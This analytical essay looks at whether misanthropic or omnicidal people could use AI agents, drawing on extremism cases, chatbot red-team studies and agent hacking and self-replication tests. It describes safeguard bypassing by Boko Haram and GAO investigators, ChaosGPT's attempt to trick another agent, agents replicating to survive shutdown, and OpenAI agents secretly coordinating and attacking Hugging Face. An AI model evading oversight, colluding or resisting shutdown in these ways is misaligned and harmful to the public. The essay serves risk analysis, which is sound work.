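The forums where people discuss efilism and promortalism have little in common with 764. They grew up around YouTube channels and Reddit pages that anyone could read, and nobody had to commit a crime to take part. An argument about suffering unites their members. The influencers whom most efilists follow have no way to give them orders. Reddit closed its main efilist forum after the Palm Springs bombing.

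Discussions of nihilistic violence often group these forums with No Lives Matter, partly because members of both talk about ending life. Baumgartner, drawing on the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, points out that efilists believe they have a moral duty, whereas nihilists deny that such a duty exists. Two ISD researchers similarly argued in Just Security that Bartkus acted on a moral and political logic and was not a nihilist. Zoschak and Keneally accordingly count his attack separately, as the only antinatalist incident of 2025.

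The efilist forums are smaller and much less violent than the Com, but someone looking for partners in omnicide would find more people there who share the goal. If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus found his supplier this way.

### The FBI's category

The FBI calls much of this "nihilistic violent extremism". It applies the term to people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that stem mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". The term appeared in court documents in early 2025. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* defends the term because police in different places had no common name for violence without a clear cause, but warns that it could hide white supremacist motives.

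In one of the first cases, Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager, murdered his parents to get money and freedom for a plot to assassinate President Trump. Authorities said he wanted to start a revolution and "save the white race". The FBI called him a nihilistic violent extremist, while Zoschak and Keneally discuss the case under white supremacism.

The threat analyst Bennett Clifford argues in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (2026) that the category is too vague and covers too many kinds of behaviour. He thinks members of 764 are mostly interested in violence, sexual gratification and influence within their group. The FBI partly agrees, cautioning in IANS's *US* (2026) that some participants want sex, status or somewhere to belong, and that investigators have to assess each person's motive separately.

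Another problem with the FBI's definition is that it requires a political, social or religious goal, while ISD's researchers define nihilistic violence by the lack of any political or ideological framework. A teenager who hurts people only to impress a chat group seems to fit ISD's definition but not the FBI's, although the FBI may well include his case in its count.

### How many cases are there?

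Reports about 764 often repeat a figure of 250 investigations from May 2025, which is a total for the whole FBI. It comes from an interview that David Scott, then head of the FBI's Counterterrorism Division, gave to ABC News. Levine and colleagues, who reported the interview, wrote that the FBI had more than 250 investigations in total and that every field office was handling at least one. The FBI also told Fox News that it was investigating at least 250 "subjects" and that all 55 offices were involved. Baumgartner wrongly wrote that each office was investigating more than 250 cases, which would make at least 13,750, when the average was about five per office.

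The number of FBI investigations into 764 and similar online networks has grown quickly. Agents had only one or two cases in 2022, according to ClickOrlando's *FBI warns violent online networks are targeting children* (2026). The FBI was investigating more than 350 people tied to these networks in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), more than 450 in May (The Cross Timbers Gazette, *FBI Dallas warns of violent online networks targeting children*, 2026) and more than 500 in July (ClickOrlando, 2026).

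In November 2026, Raia told Congress that the FBI had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism, about 85 percent more than at the start of the year, which implies roughly 800 cases in January. IANS notes that these are investigations, not attacks or convictions. The earlier figures count people tied to 764 and related networks, while the FBI treats 764 as one part of the wider category, so the difference between the figures doesn't mean that 764 nearly tripled in four months.

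The latest arrest figure covers the year to September 2025, when arrests resulting from FBI investigations rose by 490 percent, according to The Daily Wire's *FBI sees dramatic increase in arrests of nihilistic violent extremism individuals*. The percentage means little without a starting number, since a rise from 10 arrests to 59 would also be 490 percent. Seamus Hughes, who led NCITE's research on prosecutions, told Lawfare that the growth in cases reflects both a real increase and a change in how officials label them. The journalist Ken Klippenstein points out in *Pre-Teen Terrorists* that the FBI's totals also don't show how many of the people under investigation are children.

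### Mostly the abuse of children

Most charges in these cases involve the abuse or coercion of minors. By December 2025, American prosecutors had publicly charged 33 people connected with 764 and two groups that preceded it. NCITE counted 157 federal charges against 31 of them. Of those charges, 93 (59 percent) concerned child abuse material and another 30 (19 percent) the coercion or exploitation of minors.

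Only three of the 157 charges, about 2 percent, were for plans to kill: one for conspiring to kill, kidnap or maim people abroad, one for murder for hire and one for conspiracy to murder. Levine and colleagues describe a member who plotted to murder one person, a 14-year-old girl, because she had begun to resist his demands. He believed the killing would raise his standing in the network.

Charges are an imperfect guide to what people intended. Possessing illegal images is relatively easy to prove, so prosecutors may bring that charge against someone they also suspect of planning violence. The United States also has not designated 764 as a terrorist organisation, which limits the charges available there. Canada designated it in December 2025. Even so, if many members had been preparing mass killings, investigators should have found more evidence of this in the thousands of files they seized.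 The 1,474 cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many omnicidal people there are.

### Why omnicide is hard to organise

An omnicidal project needs more skill than these networks have shown. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a review of research on who might cause a global catastrophe, concludes that almost nobody has both the will and the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both and found none capable of a direct attack.

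The obvious way to gain skills is to recruit people, but each recruit might leave, confess or attract attention. Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance per year of exposing the plot, independently of the others, and the project takes three years. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95 to the power of three times the number of members:

| Members who know the plan | Chance of three years' secrecy |
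|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 5% |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and Aum shows that the real risk can be much lower. About a dozen people carried out Aum's attacks. If each had a 5 percent risk per year of giving the secret away, they would have had about a 2.5 percent chance of keeping it for the six years between the first murder and the subway attack. Aum lasted because it was lucky with the police, isolated its members and killed a man who wanted to leave. A group that meets online can't control its members in this way.

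Someone who plans to kill everyone also has little to offer recruits, who would not live to enjoy any reward. A bank robber, by contrast, can promise accomplices a share of the money, and a revolutionary can promise them a place in the new government. A member who has doubts can save everyone he loves by reporting the plot. Even a committed efilist has a reason to stay at home, because if others carried out the plan, he would get the outcome he wanted without taking any risk.

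Religious groups can avoid this problem by promising rewards after death or a place among the survivors. Members of 764 and the True Crime Community instead receive admiration from people like themselves. That reward works well for crimes that a member can record and show to others within days, but badly for a project that must stay secret for years and would kill the audience if it succeeded.

### AI agents in place of accomplices

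An AI agent could do some of an accomplice's work without a share of the proceeds. This matters more for omnicide than for other crimes because omnicide offers so few ways to reward a human helper. If agents reduced a 20-person project to two people, the chance of keeping it secret for three years in the example above would rise from 5 percent to about 74 percent. Investigators would also lose informants like the frightened recruits who exposed R.I.S.E.

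This assumes that agents could replace 18 people, but some kinds of helper are much easier to replace than others. Alexe (2026) argues in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that chatbots let people gather and organise knowledge they might once have sought from specialists, and that this early preparation can be hard for the authorities to see. But the physical obstacles that hampered Aum would remain, so an agent could more easily replace a programmer than a laboratory worker.

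In Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's model of biological attacks, an attacker has to get through a chain of steps, such as having the idea, testing it, avoiding capture and working on a large enough scale. FJehn explains that powerful actors pose the greater danger in this model because weak actors, though far more numerous, tend to fail somewhere along the chain. Sandberg and Nelson accept that this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

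As an invented example, suppose an attack takes five steps and a weak actor has a 10 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If AI raised the chance to 30 percent at every step, the overall chance would be about one in 400, which is 243 times higher. If AI gave the same help with only three steps and left two physical ones as hard as before, the overall chance would be about one in 3,700, which is 27 times higher. An attack carried out entirely by computer might have no physical steps, so AI could help with every step.

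Using an AI agent carries some of the same risks as relying on a human accomplice. The model may refuse to help, and a company that hosts it may call the police. An open-weight model on a private computer reduces both risks but is somewhat less capable.

A lone actor would also lose what other people contribute besides labour. Without a group like Aum's inner circle to keep him committed, he might lose heart more easily. He might also be unable to judge the quality of the agent's work, just as Aum's leaders could not judge Endo's.

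Lone actors and very small cells would gain the most from AI agents, since they lack skills but are already good at keeping secrets. A network like 764 would gain skills too, but its teenage members would still risk detection by sharing recordings of their crimes with strangers. Many people who seek notoriety give themselves away even when they act alone, while an efilist who cares only about the result has less reason to tell anyone.

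## What have violent and misanthropic people done with AI so far?

Violent people have mostly used AI to ask chatbots questions, as most people do, and some have also used it to make propaganda. The best-known attempt to set an AI agent against humanity, in 2023, resulted in two tweets. Agents have since become far more capable, and criminals now use them to break into companies' computer systems, but the extremists whom researchers have studied still seem to rely on chatbots and image generators.

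### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user modified Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's language models into simple agents, and told the resulting agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT could divide a goal into smaller tasks, search the web, save notes to files and start other agents to help. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user described its character as "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative" and gave it further goals, including world domination and immortality. It ran in "continuous" mode, so it would keep going until it had achieved its goals.

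The user posted a video of the results, and VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes the main steps. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about such weapons to attract followers interested in them. Later it started a second agent to do more research, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the second agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to Google. Its only effect on the outside world was two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

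The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while VICE names GPT-3.5 only as the model behind the second agent. If The Decoder is right, the same model accepted the goal of destroying humanity when running as ChaosGPT and refused to help with it when running as the second agent.

ChaosGPT was not a fully released agent, because its user was recording it and could presumably have closed the program at any time, and OpenAI could have cut off access to the model. The user's motive is unknown, but someone who seriously wanted to kill everyone would have had little reason to put the attempt on YouTube. The experiment showed that giving an agent an omnicidal goal takes no special skill. Its failure is very weak evidence of what would happen now, because the agents of 2023 could barely complete ordinary office tasks.

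No serious imitation of the experiment appears to be documented. Auto-GPT was free and the idea was famous, so other people have probably repeated it as a joke. Someone serious could also have tried and failed without telling anyone.

### The Palm Springs bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old promortalist, is the clearest case of someone with an omnicidal belief using AI before an attack. On 17 May 2025 he bombed the American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, gutted the clinic and broke the windows of nearby buildings. The clinic was closed at the time, and none of its embryos were damaged. Officials called the attack terrorism and thought the site might be the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

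*Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) sets out the US government's case against Daniel Park, Bartkus's alleged accomplice. Park, 32, who lived near Seattle, had posted in an antinatalist forum on Reddit for nearly a decade. Prosecutors alleged that he began buying a chemical used in explosives in October 2022. In January 2025 he shipped 180 pounds of it to Bartkus and then stayed with him for about two weeks. Bartkus's relatives told investigators that the two men were "running experiments" in the family's garage, but had not reported them. Park had another 90 pounds delivered to Bartkus days before the attack, and left for Poland four days after it.

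Three days before Park's visit in January, Bartkus asked an AI chat program about explosives. According to the federal complaint, the conversation was mainly about how to make the blast as powerful as possible. Ding and colleagues don't report whether the answers were correct or whether Bartkus used them.

The AI probably added little. Park had been collecting the chemical for more than two years by then, and the FBI found handwritten notes on explosives at his home, including a recipe similar to the one for the Oklahoma City bomb. Bartkus therefore seems to have had a human adviser who also brought materials and worked beside him for two weeks, which the chat program could not do. The program may have given Bartkus quick answers in private, or made him more confident before Park arrived, but the bombing would most likely have happened without it.

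Even Park's contribution is not fully established. An analysis of the site found that the bomb could have contained the chemical he supplied, but could not prove that it did. He died before a court could test the allegations.

Bartkus hoped for a planet without life, but the reported conversation was about a single bomb. Nothing in Ding and colleagues' description of the complaint suggests that he asked an AI how to end all life or tried to set up an agent to do it.

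### Other attacks and plots

Most other violent people known to have used AI had narrower aims than Bartkus. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps governments and internet companies counter terrorists online, keeps a list of public cases in which AI helped someone prepare terrorism or other mass violence. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and the group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) links those cases to more than 70 deaths. This means only that the attackers used AI, and some of the victims would surely have been killed even if they hadn't.

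A cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, according to McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. Authorities also say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

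The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, found at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part and compares them with experts' predictions about how terrorists might misuse AI. It focuses on preparation for attacks and excludes propaganda, which is far more common. Its most recent example is a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he used AI in the potential planning but have kept the details secret.

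Experts disagree about how much difference the chatbots make. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that Islamic State members in conflict zones used to coach would-be attackers over social media, and that some lone attackers now turn to chatbots instead. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI, but doubts that AI will make attacks more frequent or more successful, because many things besides information determine whether an attack works. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person could find most of the information elsewhere. He worries more about people who lack time or ability, and about chatbots acting as a "bomb-making coach" rather than just a manual.

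The Palm Springs attack fits Dass's view better, since Bartkus had plenty of other help. Hadley's argument applies mainly to people without a helper like Daniel Park, and they are harder to study because many of them give up. Emily Klein, who researches online extremism at the organisation Moonshot, told DW that a chatbot that flatters its users may also confirm a grievance long before anyone plans an attack. She added that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

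### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an armed group's use of AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. ADF Magazine reports that one former member compared a chatbot to "a human robot" and said the group had used it a lot.

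The interviewees said both of the movement's main factions regularly used AI in their military work. Each faction had its own AI unit, which put questions to chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. The units managed the accounts and the paid subscriptions, and ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the chatbots they used. Foreign Islamic State operatives came to train its allied faction between 2023 and 2025, and 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters reportedly attended one session.

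The units asked for help with weapons, explosives, tactics and reviews of past attacks. Former members said AI had helped them build more powerful bombs, and that they had learned from it to send small groups of fighters where they had once sent 200 and lost 60. Some of the advice was disastrous, or they applied it badly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film to get fighters over trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. Like Aum's leaders, these commanders acted on technical advice they had trouble judging.

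When a chatbot refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal, switched accounts or asked their foreign trainers for help. The study relies on people's memories of older models and did not test whether the same tricks still work, so it supports a narrower claim than ICCT's conclusion that terrorists can easily bypass every safeguard. It also doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

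Some former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to the idea themselves. Juelich treats this as a warning that terrorists may ask AI for help with chemical and biological weapons, but notes that the group's use of AI remains conventional. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of omnicidal intent. Boko Haram wants to rule people under its version of Islamic law, so it has the same reason as the Islamic State to avoid a weapon that kills everyone.

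The study's most worrying finding is that Boko Haram's use of AI is organised. Its specialists try again after a refusal, where a teenager may give up, and the unit keeps the skill if one of them leaves. But the same structure would make releasing an agent unattractive to the group's leaders, who don't even let most of their own fighters use a chatbot.

### Propaganda

Jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including incels) and nihilistic networks such as 764 all make pictures and videos with AI. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (VOX-Pol, 2026), by Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, compares these four categories.

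All four used the same technology, but to make different things. Jihadists mostly avoided gore, which might alert a platform's moderators, and human faces, which their religious rules forbid. They preferred symbols such as lions and horses, and sometimes hid a leader's portrait in a landscape as an optical illusion. The extreme right produced jokes and memes, including cheerful scenes of mass murderers labelled with the number of people they had killed. Some of these attracted thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. Macdonald and Czerwinsky also found crude AI-generated memes throughout the nihilistic communities.

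The nihilistic networks come closest to misanthropy. Their members want attention from one another online, and they have used AI to make memes that entertain that audience. People can make a meme that celebrates killing without planning to kill anyone, and these networks had been making such images for years before AI made it easier. Still, the comparison shows that extremists adapt a tool to habits they already have.

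### What chatbots tell people who ask

Several organisations have posed as attackers to find out what chatbots will tell them. In a study published in March 2026, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN pretended to be 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested gave help, such as advice on targets or weapons, in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026).

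Tech Against Terrorism ran a broader test, with almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. It asked each question once, in English, and did not argue after a refusal. The models refused completely in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Assuming the full refusals contained no such help, roughly three-quarters of the other responses did.

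Press accounts have muddled these results. DW put the number of requests at more than 2,300, and both DW and ICCT said at some point that a third of the models helped. Tech Against Terrorism found that a third of the responses were useful. These claims differ because a single model might refuse one request and answer the next.

The average also includes two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed. These two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If each model received the same number of requests, and these two gave a useful answer every time they complied, the other 25 models would have given usable help about 28 percent of the time. The altered models therefore explain only a small part of the result.

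The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Changing the stated purpose of a request from harmful to legitimate raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, even though the technical content stayed the same. Companies seem to have trained their models to recognise bad intentions more than dangerous content. Such training would stop an attacker who states his plans openly, but most attackers have no reason to do so.

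In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported a larger test of more than 130 models, in which three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 overall. If a test contained 300 questions about mass-casualty subjects, a model that gave such an answer to an average of one in 300 would fail about 63 percent of the time. This strict standard makes sense because one good answer on these subjects could matter, but a model that fails may still refuse nearly everything.

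The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested instead whether persistent users could get attack plans out of chatbots. In spring 2026 its investigators tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each chatbot once. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced plans, each in less than 12 hours, and that GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and surveillance and consulting experts. The chatbots' safeguards refused requests, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with well-known techniques.

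GAO is concerned that chatbots assembled existing information within hours, a task that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Four successes in four attempts is a small sample. If the true success rate were only 47 percent, investigators would still succeed all four times in about one of every 20 such tests. GAO's staff were also professional investigators with time to spend, so Boko Haram's trained users probably resemble them more than a lone teenager would. Nobody built a bomb or attacked anything to see whether the plans worked.

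These tests measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. A chatbot could refuse most single questions and still give usable help to someone who spends an afternoon rephrasing them. If each attempt independently had a one-in-three chance of producing usable help, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 87 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a question may refuse them all, but GAO's experience suggests that repeated attempts improve the chance of success.

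All of the tests concern advice. None involved asking an agent to carry out an attack or checking whether it would keep going after its user had left.

### A hacker's swarm of agents

By autumn 2026, one criminal had used AI agents far more extensively than any known extremist. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a free tool to send AI agents against more than 1,200 online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The attacks affected more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker John Deere. The agents worked for about 23 hours, and each successful break-in cost about $50 in AI usage.

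Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the attacks and considered the agents' techniques sophisticated. He also found several other criminals using the same tool, one of whom stole credit card information. The damage from the largest campaign is less clear. John Deere said it had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the site involved held none.

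The hacker's agents did far more by themselves than ChaosGPT had, but the hacker still directed them. A thief normally wants to collect what the agents steal and to stop them if they attract attention. Harrison Dupré gives no sign that the hacker had given up the ability to do either.

The case rules out the explanation that extremists haven't used agents in attacks because agents don't work. More likely, criminals have better reasons to use them. A break-in happens entirely on computers, while the attackers described above wanted to shoot, stab or bomb people, and agents that can break into an online shop are still far from being able to kill anyone. Hackers also profit from each success, which gives them a reason to learn a new tool and pay for it.

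### No known released agent

The table sorts the main cases by whether people used the AI as an adviser, a directed tool or a released agent. Only ChaosGPT comes close to being a released agent. Propaganda has a separate label because it doesn't fit these categories well, since it supports violence without carrying out any part of an attack.

| Case | User's apparent aim | What the AI did | Type of use |
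|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Unknown, possibly entertainment | Searched the web and posted two tweets | Unattended agent that its user could still stop |
| Boko Haram, from about 2023 | Winning a war | Advised on weapons and tactics | Adviser |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Attacking a clinic, in the hope that all life would end | Discussed explosives | Adviser |
| Pirkkala, 2025 | Attacking classmates | Helped write a manifesto | Propaganda tool |
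| New Delhi, 2025 | Jihadist attack | Helped research bomb-making | Adviser |
| Extremist images and videos | Attention and recruits | Made the material | Propaganda tool |
| Agent swarm, 2026 | Probably money | Broke into companies' websites | Directed tool |

In every case that led to deaths, people carried out the violence themselves. An AI that only gives advice leaves the attacker in control, which suits someone who has a particular victim in mind or wants to be present during the attack. Most of these people would have had no use for an AI agent that acted without them.

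We can't learn much from these cases about how omnicidal people would use AI, because hardly any of the users were omnicidal. The bomber Bartkus was the only one known to have both wanted all life to end and attacked anyone. The anonymous user behind ChaosGPT would be a second omnicidal person only if the stated goal was sincere.

### What the record may be missing

The collections of cases would miss some released agents because of how researchers selected the cases. ICCT's analysis covers plots in which people used chatbots, and Tech Against Terrorism's list covers cases in which AI acted as an assistant, so it is unsurprising that they mostly show AI giving advice. Even if Tech Against Terrorism had drawn 30 cases at random from all violent uses of AI and found no released agent, up to about 10 percent of all cases could still have involved one.

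Failed attempts are especially easy to miss. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. The attempt became public because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and could see what users asked. No company sees what people ask an open-weight model running on a private computer. If someone released an agent from such a computer and it achieved nothing, the only record might be a few files, which that person could delete.

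DW notes that security agencies often don't release information about how attackers used AI, and the Montreal case shows how little may be public months after an arrest. Researchers therefore learn most from cases that reach court. Because that can take years, today's record may largely reflect the AI tools of 2024 and 2025.

Other biases exaggerate the role of AI. More than a billion people use it, so many attackers will have consulted a chatbot for the same reason they used a search engine. Investigators can recover the conversations, and journalists find them newsworthy. DW mentions that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had asked ChatGPT who would be legally responsible for a fire caused by a cigarette. An answer to that question would hardly have helped anyone start a fire, though the question may be useful to a prosecutor.

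A released agent that killed large numbers of people would be much harder to overlook than one that failed. Investigators would certainly look into the deaths, though they might take a while to work out that no human was directing the agent. No such case is known, which is good evidence that nobody has yet used a released agent to kill on that scale, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tried.

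## What would a released agent have to do, and would it do what its releaser wanted?

To kill most of humanity, a released AI agent would need a capable model that accepted the goal, computers and money to keep running, and some way to survive once people tried to shut it down. It would also need a way to use software to physically harm nearly everyone. There is strong evidence that models can now break into computer networks by themselves, but hardly any evidence that an agent could use such access to kill people across the world. Even an agent that had all of this might not keep working towards its releaser's goal.

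*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes AI risks as chains that run from a hazard, such as a model with dangerous skills, through an event to the resulting harm. A released agent would have to get from hazard to harm with nobody directing it.

### Breaking into a hardened network

The best evidence on hacking comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI planted a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that none was planted in this one. The models started without a company login, on a computer that could reach the network. AISI told them only their objective, which was to take administrative control of the research division's systems.

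| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the test network to hold out for much longer. Besides applying known tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own software, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

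GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so we can be about 95 percent confident that its true success rate on this network is above 78 percent. Its success rate on real networks could be much lower. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main differences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Software protected the computers automatically, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

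OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its result supports that rating for both Astra models. The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it set GPT-6 Astra tasks on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". The model's ability is therefore uneven, and an agent on a global mission would meet some targets that it could not break into.

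### Finding a model that accepts the goal

Refusal training is improving. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around it, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so someone who wanted to leave an agent running for months would probably prefer an open-weight model.

Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared models on an index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that two other open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten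 months through most of 2025.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability will appear around May or June 2027. This projection is based on a few models, and AISI warned that its measurements could not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

Anthropic examined GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in this comparison, but other evidence points the same way. The non-profit SaferAI tested the previous version,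 GLM-5.2, and found that it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A model may accept a technical task without accepting the purpose behind it. In tests like SaferAI's, the model gets a bounded problem, such as finding a flaw in a program. An agent on an omnicidal mission would have to keep choosing such tasks for itself because they served that mission. ChaosGPT accepted its goal in 2023, but that is almost no evidence of what a more capable model would do. No public test seems to have measured how long a current open-weight model would pursue such a goal.

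### Computers and money

An agent needs a computer to run on for as long as it works. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's test cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, one agent working around the clock would cost about $260 a day, or $96,000 a year, and 100 agents would cost nearly $10 million a year. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded 100 agents for a year, but Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, probably could not have afforded even one.

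Running a model at home avoids these bills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. The strongest open-weight models are too big for a single home computer, so a releaser with little money would have to accept a model that lags behind the best ones, or fewer hours of work from a stronger one.

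The agent could in principle earn or steal what it needed. The hacker whose agents broke into online shops in 2026 paid about $50 for each success, so theft could plausibly cover an agent's costs. But that hacker was there to collect the proceeds, and an agent that had to steal every week would keep leaving clues for banks and police. Although the prices are well documented, there is little evidence that an agent could support itself for months.

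### Surviving attempts to shut it down

An agent on one computer stops running when somebody unplugs it. To survive a determined search, it would have to copy itself to other machines faster than defenders removed the copies. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests skills that an agent would need for this, such as renting computers, obtaining a model's parameters and keeping copies running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when tested on the hardest version of each group. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

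Those results are now old. The 2026 paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that models can break into machines and copy themselves without human help. This is good evidence that replication is possible, but a test environment differs from the internet, where owners notice strange activity on their machines and repair the flaws that let intruders in.

Whether a released agent spreads or disappears depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast defenders remove the copies. Suppose, as a simple model, that it starts with 100 copies, and each week defenders remove 30 percent of them while 20 percent make a new copy. The total shrinks by a tenth each week, and the agent is almost certainly gone within a year. If 40 percent make a new copy instead, the total grows by a tenth each week and passes 14,000 after a year. A modest change in either rate can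 therefore decide the outcome. Nobody has measured these rates for a real agent facing organised defenders.

The need for powerful hardware also slows replication. Most office computers and phones can't run a large model. An agent could install a small control program on them that uses a model hosted elsewhere, but then whoever hosted the model could cut off access.

The most detailed account of agents working together outside their limits concerns an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered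 a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attacking agents managed to run their own commands on its servers.

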